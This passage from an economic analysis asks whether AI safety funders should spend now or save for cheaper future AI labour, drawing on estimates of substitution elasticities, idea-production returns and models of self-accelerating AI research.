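
No one has directly measured τ for safety research. The closest evidence comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes), but released only 1.3 times as much software.

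Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a chain of CES functions, in which the output of each stage combines with human effort at the next. The best-fitting elasticity is 0.25. If τ were that low in the example, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output by only 26 percent. But the model assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. Developers who have stopped typing code could spend more time reviewing and releasing it, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher.

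Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR allows for this kind of adjustment. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that staff used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only the coding. If code and other work were perfect complements, staff would want more code only in step with their other work, so they could have produced at most twice as much code. At an elasticity of 0.3, the eightfold rise would mean that AI had made coding about 114 times as fast and that coding now took 3.5 percent of their time. At 0.5, coding would be about 23 times as fast and take 17 percent of their time. Kwa finds a larger speedup than that implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least about 0.5.

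Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and the limit is sensitive to how many lines of code AI needs for a job. Kwa considers the possibility that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. The same 23-fold cap on coding speed would then allow an elasticity as low as 0.28, close to Demirer and colleagues' estimate. This elasticity is also between coding and other work, so it matches τ only to the extent that AI does the coding and people do the rest.

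Evidence from firms that have replaced people with AI seems more favourable to the additive view. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that the firms most exposed to AI spent about three cents on AI for every dollar they stopped spending on labour from online marketplaces. Such work often comes in self-contained pieces, so the finding is better evidence of the price of tasks that AI can take over than of the value of AI labour when other tasks still need people.

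Tadepalli uses a baseline of 0.61, taken from a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, and a range from 0 to 0.83. In the example, a later dollar of AI labour is worth 0.27 times one today at the baseline and 3.3 times at the top of the range, so we can't tell from this evidence which side of the flip point safety research is on. Davidson gives two reasons to distrust such estimates for compute, and both apply equally to people. First, substitution usually looks easier over long periods, once organisations have rearranged their work. Second, economists typically estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of inputs varies about twofold, while in the example it changes a hundredfold.

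### When AI can do more of the tasks

So far, the weights on people and AI have stayed the same while AI labour got cheaper. But models also learn to do new tasks, and in Tadepalli's model the weights depend on α, the share of research tasks that AI can do:

R = [(1 − α)^(1/τ) · H^ρ + α^(1/τ) · M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When α is ½, this formula gives the same relative changes as the earlier one. In the next table, τ stays at ½, the worst case for saving in the first table, while AI's share of the tasks rises and its price falls 100-fold. Research output is scaled so that today's is 100.

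| Share of tasks AI can do later | Research output later | A dollar of AI labour later | One more researcher later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 198 | 0.04 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 734 | 1.2 | 13 |
| 90% | 2,762 | 25 | 31 |
| 99% | 5,050 | 100 | 1 |

The answer reverses when AI can do about 74 percent of the tasks, or about 62 percent at Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61. At 99 percent, the result is the same as with perfect substitutes, even though τ is still ½, because there is so much AI labour, and so little that only people can do, that researchers are no longer scarce. The additive and multiplicative views can therefore both be right, at different stages of automation.

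For a funder who wants to buy AI labour, the share of the work that still needs a person therefore matters at least as much as the price. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon* to estimate how fast that share is shrinking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, so one doubling would take AI from half the tasks to 80 percent. With the most cautious value Tadepalli considers, each doubling automates about 30 percent, and it would take two doublings to pass the flip point at τ = ½. These figures assume that longer tasks are harder for AI and that METR's software and research tasks resemble the work in question, but safety research may contain more short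 tasks that depend on judgment.

The same trend limits the case for training people. In the example, the value of another researcher peaks when AI can do about 90 percent of the tasks and is back to today's level at 99 percent. AI would go from doing half the tasks to 99 percent in about a year and a half on the central estimate and about four years on the cautious one, so a student who starts a doctorate now could finish after the peak.

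## Estimates of how far compute and researchers replace each other

AI labour bought later will need experiments to work with, and how much a shortage of them matters depends on σ, the experiment elasticity. Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ from the records of AI companies. One version of their model gave 2.58, which would mean thinking can easily replace experiment compute. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

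### What companies bought as prices changed

A company that buys its research as cheaply as it can will shift money between staff and compute until the last dollar adds the same amount in both. Write K for research compute, H for staff, w for the wage and r for the price of compute. The CES function then implies

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 company-years, gave each company its own constant, and read σ off the slope. The data run to 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. (Those dates add up to only 25 company-years.)

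Many of the numbers are partly guesswork. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that counts researchers together with operations and product staff. Company accounts give total pay at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Their compute prices are cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Their estimates of research compute are the roughest. A news outlet reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

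### Why the two versions disagree

The baseline version uses raw computing power, while the other uses the number of experiments, based on the assumption that a useful experiment has to grow in step with the company's largest models, called *frontier* models.

The same purchases can then give opposite answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company ends up using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2. Suppose also that training a frontier model now takes 1,000 times as much compute. An experiment that uses a fixed fraction of that compute then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. Measured in these experiments, σ is ½, because a hundredfold rise in price led to only a tenfold cut in their number.

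The real data have the same pattern. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute while chips became much cheaper relative to wages and frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. The growing share suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes if the price of compute is measured by the price of chips, and complements if it is measured by the cost of a frontier-sized experiment.

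Chance doesn't explain the gap between the baseline and frontier estimates. Allowing for errors in the data, the baseline has a standard error of 0.66, which puts σ roughly between 1.3 and 3.9, and the frontier version has a standard error of 0.42, which puts σ below about 0.7. Leaving out 2024, or using DeepMind alone, changes little. Using only the years since 2020, however, lowers the baseline estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of more than 0.6, so a value below 1 is consistent with the recent data.

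Discussing an early version of the work, the two economists said they would choose the frontier specification if they had to pick one. If the baseline were right, adding frontier model size to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to below zero. They admitted that this reasoning is far from conclusive, because adding a control can make an estimate worse when both specifications are wrong.

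The frontier version holds training compute fixed. Because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, this also fixes research compute and leaves only headcount to vary. The −0.10 estimate therefore reflects how total headcount moved with wages and chip prices, and gives no separate information about research compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

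### Objections and replies

One reader of the early version calculated that its figures implied about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI, although the company had spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024. According to the reply, an error of the same proportion every year would change the constant but not the slope, and would bias σ only if it grew or shrank as relative prices changed, though the mismatch should still make people less sure of the result. The one-third ratio is open to the same doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would be nine times as much as final training runs used. The two figures may define research compute differently, but if the true ratio rose over the decade, both versions are inaccurate.

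Another reader doubted that the companies were minimising costs. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. A cost-minimising company would then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader thought Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much, a ninefold discrepancy. The reply put OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, a ratio that would still leave a discrepancy of about 3.5-fold.

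A company might have ordinary reasons for not balancing its spending as the method requires. A fast-growing one may be limited by how many new people it can train and manage, whatever it pays them. With bulk discounts and partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, a company may not pay the rental price for chips. Staff get much of their pay in shares, which the reader thought were worth hundreds of times more than in 2017. The reply accepted that such costs would bias σ, especially if they changed over the years, and suggested adding earlier staff numbers to the regression as a partial remedy.

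The objection that changed the estimate most was that better algorithms let a company run the same experiment with less computation, so the price of useful compute has fallen faster than the rental price of chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the baseline estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89. A check in the published paper that adjusts compute prices gives the same number, with a standard error of about 0.12. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and their main result is above it. The frontier estimate does not change, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion.

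A low σ is also less of an obstacle when experiments need less compute. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for thinking and for experiments at similar rates, neither input becomes much scarcer than the other. This works as long as researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, which take less compute to train every year.

All these estimates assume that σ is constant and that all researchers are equally good. Neither assumption is likely to hold as AI labour grows by orders of magnitude. If σ is above 1 now and falls later, AI research could speed up for a while and then stall, a possibility also raised in the early discussion.

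### Borrowing a number from factories

Before there were estimates from AI companies, people borrowed one from manufacturing. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing was about 0.7 and had been stable since 1970. They used data on individual plants, combining substitution within each plant with the shift of business between plants. In the journal version, Oberfield and Raval (2021) give a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and find a slight decline over time.

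Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses the 0.7 estimate to argue that better software alone can't keep AI progress accelerating. If compute and researchers were as hard to substitute for each other as machines and workers, the acceleration would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. The article acknowledges that evidence of this kind is poor and that AI research might be unusual.

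Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reconstructs the argument with the CES function. If σ is below 1, compute is fixed and thinking becomes unlimited, research output levels off at this multiple of today's:

b^(1/κ), where κ = 1 − 1/σ

Davidson sets b, the weight on experiment compute, at ½. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that about two thirds of research spending at a leading AI company goes to compute, which suggests a higher weight. The table applies the formula to the estimates so far and gives research output as a multiple of today's, with experiment compute held fixed. The third and fourth columns use equal weights.

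| Source of the estimate | σ | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking | Unlimited, compute weight ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier version | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oberfield and Raval, 2021, low end | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval, 2014 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Davidson, low end | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 7.6 |
| Whitfill and Wu, baseline with adjusted prices | 0.89 | 7.3 | 325 | 29 |
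| Whitfill and Wu, baseline | 2.58 | 35 | no limit | no limit |

The third column matters most to a funder who expects AI labour to become a hundred times cheaper. Raising σ from 0.7 to 0.89 only about doubles the gain, from 3.7 to 7.3. The same change raises the ceiling with unlimited thinking from 5 to 325, so the value of σ matters more to people forecasting an intelligence explosion than to a donor.

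Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because lower values imply a ceiling on the speed of AI software progress that seems too low. At 0.7, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could not make AI software improve more than about five times as fast as it does today. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because these researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory has much less room for such gains. However, the ceiling also depends on compute's weight. If that weight is two thirds, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of 7.6, and σ has to be about 0.89 for the ceiling to reach 30.

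Factory estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI labour may become smarter and faster as well as more plentiful. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Compute might limit that gain less than it limits the gain from extra people, because a good researcher wastes fewer experiments.

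Davidson disputes the frontier version because frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. If σ were close to zero and only near-frontier experiments counted, progress should have slowed.

But Epoch AI's more recent *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, the steady progress that Davidson points to came partly from companies building bigger models, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not count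 on it continuing.

Davidson concludes that there is a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, took over the work. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the recent rate.

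Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments, and one said experiments were already queued for compute. Their guesses for the overall pace of progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times the normal rate. The most cautious researcher expected three years of progress in two years, and the most optimistic expected sixty years of progress in three.

With equal weights and fixed compute, a 900-fold rise in thinking doubles research output if σ is about 0.5 and raises it 20-fold if σ is about 0.93. By this conversion, every answer implies a σ below 1. The conversion assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort. If researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, the implied values are higher, and the most optimistic answer could imply a σ above 1.

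The five researchers disagreed most about how much they could learn from small experiments. One thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5 percent, while another thought it would speed it up tenfold. Small experiments mainly take time to code, and AI labour would remove nearly all of that time. But some methods don't work on small models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

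Forethought found the five through its interviewers' contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The five were also guessing about a situation none of them had seen. Their answers are still useful because they concern AI research itself, and they are closer to the factory estimates and Davidson's range than to 2.58 or zero.

### Experiments that could settle it

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings on substitutability inconclusive. This is partly a judgement on Whitfill and Wu's own work. The open question is still whether researchers need more experiment compute as training runs grow. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper adds no new estimate of σ.

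How companies use their own chips is some evidence. In early 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to coding inference rose a hundredfold. The company could have used those chips for experiments but chose more AI labor instead, which looks like substitution. But the models had also become able to do more of the work, and the share may have started close to zero, so the rise doesn't give a value for σ.

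Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements those researchers find. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomise the amount of labour. They suggest that using AI labour in place of people would be cheaper, and that only surveying managers would be cheaper still. The managers would estimate how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

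Those three answers show whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements. Doubling researchers multiplies progress by some factor, and so does doubling compute. If the product of those two factors is smaller than the factor from doubling both, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. For example, if doubling either input alone raises progress by a third and doubling both doubles it, the product is 1.78, which is less than 2, and σ is ½. If doubling either alone raises progress by half, the product is 2.25 and the inputs are substitutes. Managers' guesses about doublings would still be weak evidence about the effect of a hundredfold change.

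### A direct estimate for safety research

All the estimates above are of σ in capability research or manufacturing. A donor to AI safety also needs τ, the labour elasticity, for safety research, and can't use these estimates of σ as its value.

Whitfill and Wu's method could in principle estimate τ by using a regression to compare the ratio of AI labour to human labour in safety teams with the ratio of salaries to the price of AI labour. This would require records of what the teams spend on inference, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on inference for research. It would also require a unit of AI labour that stays the same from one model to the next. The most serious problem is that AI labour gets cheaper at the same time as it becomes capable of new tasks. If a team bought more of it because a new model could finally do the job, the increase would look like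 a response to the lower price, and the estimate of τ would be too high.

A randomised trial avoids that problem. Funders could give some safety teams twice the AI budget, some twice the researchers and some both. All teams would have the same models and enough compute for their experiments, and reviewers would score the results without knowing what each team had received. Cunningham and colleagues similarly ask for data on what companies get for their money when they spend it on AI agents, on people, or on the two working together.

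The trial would have to measure output precisely. Suppose that doubling the researchers raises output by 60 percent and doubling both inputs doubles it. If doubling the AI budget alone raises output by 10 percent, τ is about 0.4. If it raises output by 25 percent, τ is 1. Those values are on opposite sides of the flip point for a later dollar of AI labour, and a trial with a few dozen teams and subjective scores might not distinguish them. Teams would also need time to reorganise around the extra AI labour, or the trial would measure only how well AI labour and researchers replace each other in the short run.

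### Whether safety research needs less compute

The estimates of σ use company figures that don't separate safety teams from everyone else. If safety research uses less experiment compute per researcher, compute has a smaller weight, and the field gains more from extra thinking even at the same σ. With σ = 0.7 and 100 times as much thinking, output rises 3.7-fold if compute and thinking have equal weights, but about 15-fold if experiments take only a fifth of the field's spending. The maximum gain from unlimited thinking, with compute held fixed, rises from 5-fold to about 43-fold.

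Some safety work probably needs little compute and is limited more by talent. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed said this about fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model and uses a small fraction of compute. The same is true of finding better prompts and building tools around a model. A safety project that tests or adjusts a finished model doesn't have to pay to train it.

Other safety work needs large models for the reason given in the interviews. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is one of the main methods for making models behave as their developers intend, and a team that tested it only on GPT-2 might have abandoned it. For such work, σ may be close to the frontier version's estimate.

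A low level of spending on experiments can also mean that a team can't get chips. A safety group with a small allocation from its company, or a university group that can't afford to train large models, would seem to need little compute when it has too little. Cheap AI labour would then help less than the budget suggests, and a donor might do more good by paying for experiments. A donor can check by asking the group what it would do with twice the compute and no new staff.

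## How effort turns into knowledge, and the cost of a late surge

A funder who saves up for cheap AI labour plans to do a lot of research in a short time. Even if AI can replace people and there are enough chips for the experiments, doing the work all at once produces less than doing it gradually. The idea-production function gives a way to estimate how much less. Economists mostly use a version that Charles Jones published in 1995. It gives the rate at which knowledge grows, Ȧ, from research effort, L, and existing knowledge, A:

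Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

This is the first section's equation with 1 − β in place of φ and the scale factor left out. λ is still the parallel-work exponent, and β determines how much harder further improvement becomes as knowledge grows. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves a technology by the same percentage every year. If β is ½, the team's yearly percentage gain halves each time the technology becomes four times as good.

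The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, r. When a field grows steadily, L^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, so knowledge grows by r percent for each 1 percent that effort grows.

### How much harder ideas get

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from computer chips. Chip density has doubled about every two years for decades, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They find that research productivity has also declined in every other area they examine. Returns to chip research have still been high. Density grew by about 35 percent a year and the number of researchers by about 7 percent, which puts r at about 5.

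Estimates for software are lower. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fits the Jones equation to chess engines and other kinds of software. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, summarises the results as an r of about 1.25. For AI algorithms, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues get 1 by dividing a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by a threefold yearly rise in research inputs.

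Over short stretches, ideas may not get harder to find. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. METR (2026) interviewed two of its most prolific contributors and estimated that each 1 percent cut in training time took about 16 hours of human work. That figure hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, so β was close to zero. The contributors said that good ideas were running out but that their tools and intuition were improving. METR doubts that these two effects would keep offsetting each other over a wider range.

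The timing of a budget depends on λ, though, and most of these studies measure only the ratio r, because steady growth looks the same whether λ and β are both large or both small. *GATE* sets λ at 0.4 and then picks the β that gives the right ratio. The older studies listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimate the exponent on research effort at anywhere from 0.10 to 0.85. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled many such studies, and Erdil and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort. They interpret a companion analysis, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), as evidence that ideas get harder to find only slowly.

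Erdil and colleagues also explain why nobody has estimated λ precisely. A researcher studying chess engines could count only the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first number grows much faster than the second. Often no measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference, which would mean a λ of zero. All these figures come from patents, chips and software, and nobody has an estimate for safety research.

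### The cost of a late surge

The following illustration is this report's own. A field has a budget that buys B units of effort at today's prices, and it can spread the money evenly over N periods or spend it all in the last one. By the last period, a dollar buys k times as much effort. Leaving β aside for a moment, the two plans produce

spread evenly: N · (B/N)^λ = N^(1−λ) · B^λ

all in the last period: (k·B)^λ = k^λ · B^λ

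Waiting is better if k^λ is larger than N^(1−λ), that is, if

k > N^((1−λ)/λ)

The second column below gives the break-even values for ten periods. The last two columns give the best share of the budget to keep for the last period if AI makes effort 10 or 100 times cheaper by then, assuming the field can divide the money however it likes.

| λ | Break-even k for ten periods | Share to keep, 10 times cheaper | Share to keep, 100 times cheaper |
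|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| ¾ | 2.2 | 99% | almost 100% |
| ½ | 10 | 53% | 92% |
| ¼ | 1,000 | 19% | 34% |

The break-even column favours waiting because it assumes that the steady spender pays the old price throughout, like an employer with ten-year staff contracts. If that spender could also buy the cheap labour in the tenth period, k would have to be about 17 instead of 10 for waiting to break even at λ = ½.

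If λ is 0.4, as in *GATE*, the break-even k is 32. If λ is 0.3, the value Cook and Corlouer used for research spending, it is 215. Across the older studies' range for λ of 0.10 to 0.85, the break-even falls from a billion to 1.5. With so little known about λ, the two right-hand columns are a better guide than the break-even, because they rarely put everything in one period.

β really does drop out, provided it is above zero. Dividing the Jones equation by A^(1−β) and adding up over time shows that A^β rises in proportion to the sum of L^λ over all the periods. The final stock of knowledge therefore depends only on that sum, and the order of the work makes no difference. When β is below 1, early results do speed up later work, but the people who did the early work had less to build on, and the two effects cancel exactly.

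That result depends on treating all knowledge as interchangeable, but some knowledge helps later work far more than its share of the total would suggest. In the speedrun, METR found that, by an AI judge's estimates of the hours, an original improvement took about eight times as much effort per 1 percent gain as one copied from existing work. Safety researchers who work out a method early could similarly save a later team most of the effort of inventing it. The gain is largest if the early work gives AI systems something they lack, such as a reliable way to check their answers.

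The formula also describes a whole field, or a funder big enough to set its pace. A small donor who waits adds little to the crowding, but their money achieves less if other funders spend heavily at the same time. Suppose AI labour becomes 100 times cheaper and works as well as human labour, so the field's effort rises 100-fold on the same budget. At λ = ½, one more unit of effort then adds a tenth as much knowledge as it does now. A dollar buys 100 times as much effort, so it is worth ten times as much as today. If other funders have also saved and spend ten times their usual budget in that period, the dollar is worth about three times as much as today. With the same surge at λ = ¼, it would be worth only 0.56 times as much as today, and the donor should have spent it earlier.

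### Whether AI workers get in each other's way

Part of the loss from adding people to a field comes from hiring. When a field doubles quickly, the new researchers are often less able than the old ones, and competition for the good ones raises salaries. Neither problem applies to copies of a model, since the thousandth copy is as good as the first. Copies can also read each other's notes immediately, and a manager can assign each one a different approach.

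But copies of a model tend to duplicate each other's ideas more than people with different backgrounds do. In METR's test of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, one run of GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly permutations of three settings. More copies of that agent might have tried the same permutations. If duplicated ideas are the main reason λ is below 1, λ could be lower for AI labour than for human labour.

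AI systems can also think faster, which may avoid some of the duplication. One researcher working at 100 times normal speed sees the result of each step before choosing the next, while 100 researchers working in parallel have to choose their steps before seeing each other's results. In the model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), AI researchers eventually think 120 times as fast as people. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and one reader of the essay complained of seeing no justification for its estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour.

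A funder could get some evidence cheaply by giving the same safety problem to 10 copies of a model and then to 100, and counting how many different useful results each group produces.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some research steps can't start until others finish, and money doesn't shorten the wait. Suppose a safety project needs twelve rounds of work, each with a month of thinking and a month in which a model trains. People would need two years. AI labour that thinks instantly would still need one year, because each round depends on the last and the training runs have to happen one after another. If the takeoff period lasts 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, such a project has to start in the first six months to finish in time. A two-year study of how a deployed system behaves would not fit.

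More chips help only when researchers can do the twelve training runs in parallel, which means choosing all twelve before seeing any results and wasting many of them. In METR's interviews, the speedrun contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed, and one spent about 20 hours tinkering before finding a signal worth following. A team in a hurry would pay for many more failed runs at once.

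The values of λ in the table may therefore be too high for a short takeoff period. Economists estimate them from changes over years or decades, long enough to do steps in order. With a deadline a few months away, doubling the budget for work of this kind adds very little.

### When AI research speeds itself up

The size of the surge a saver needs depends on how long cheap AI labour is available before AI outgrows human control or the important decisions have been made. That period could be short if better AI speeds up AI research and that research produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute.

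In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given level of ability takes. Better algorithms affect their own improvement directly, with the elasticity 1 − β in the Jones equation, and also indirectly by making AI systems more capable. Progress keeps accelerating if the two effects add up to more than 1. When people, AI and experiments combine into a single measure of research effort, the condition becomes

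r · e · m > 1

where r is the return to research, e is how much research effort rises with AI capability, and m is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score, which makes m about 6.5. With r at 1, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per point.

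Suppose algorithms become 1 percent more efficient and the score rises by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, effort rises by about 1 percent, enough to produce another 1 percent gain in efficiency. If each point adds less than 15 percent, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain was about 9 percent. Between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers went from little measurable benefit to reporting that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly, a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also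 covers the engineers' own tasks, which are only part of research.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 percent, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain a little over half as large. With training compute fixed, these gains would add up over many rounds to make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, though it would not keep accelerating. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic fits a loop of roughly this strength but could have other causes.

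Small changes to the inputs reverse the conclusion. The paper assumes algorithmic progress is threefold a year, but the estimates it lists range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. At tenfold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding suggests that effort now grows much faster than threefold a year. If effort grew tenfold while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would rise to 32 percent. The 9 percent gain per point is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19 percent.

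Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR's note on the paper, two of its co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is good evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about 2027.

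### How long cheap AI labour might last

An acceleration could also stop early, which Cunningham and colleagues call a *growth spurt*. AI may be good at improving some algorithms but not others. If two processes each take half the compute in training, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other process. Some algorithms also have natural limits. For example, if chips run at half their maximum efficiency, better algorithms can at most double their speed.

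A growth spurt is the best case for a funder who saves. AI labour becomes cheap and stays cheap after capabilities stop advancing rapidly, so the funder can spread the spending over years. Spreading a given late budget over a period three times as long produces 1.7 times as much knowledge at λ = ½ and 2.3 times as much at λ = ¼. In a full self-sustaining acceleration, the funder loses that gain and might not have time to spend the money at all.

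Slower growth in compute would also give savers more time. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute, rather than human or AI labour, limits algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they calculated in November 2025 that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Both dates look too late, because the old trend had time horizons doubling every seven months, much slower than the 131 days that Tadepalli uses. The four-year delay still shows how much depends on compute. Because the model assumes that AI labour alone can't accelerate progress, funders can't use it to estimate how likely such an acceleration is.

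An acceleration in AI research also may not spread to safety research. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities, which help with tasks like optimising algorithms, are more likely to accelerate before broad ones. Algorithms are easy to score, but safety research may depend more on judgment that nobody can score quickly. If so, the takeoff period could begin before AI labour is much use for safety research, and a saver would have less time than the price of AI labour suggests.

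### The apple-picking model

In everything so far, a single number has stood for the productivity of AI labour. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. People are slower and can reach the whole tree. With h for the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A for spending on people and on AI, and r_H and r_A for how fast each finds apples, the share left on the tree is

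h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Suppose people find 1 percent of the remaining improvements for each $10,000 spent, and AI can find only 30 percent of all the improvements but finds those ten times as fast.

| Spending | Found by AI alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| $100,000 | 19% | 9.5% |
| $343,000 | 29% | 29% |
| $1 million | 30% | 63% |

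Someone who ran a $10,000 trial would conclude that AI is about three times as good as people, but at $1 million AI is less than half as good. The best way to use $1 million is to spend the first $135,000 on AI and the rest on people, which finds 67 percent.

Cheaper AI labour still can't reach the upper branches. If AI became 100 times cheaper in the example, it would find its 30 percent for under $10,000, but $1 million would still buy only 30 percent. If instead its reach grew to 90 percent at the old price, $1 million would buy 90 percent. A funder who waits is therefore betting much more on more capable models than on cheaper ones. The late-surge table doesn't account for this because it holds λ constant however much the field spends, whereas in the apple-picking model each extra dollar spent on AI labour yields less until a better model comes out.

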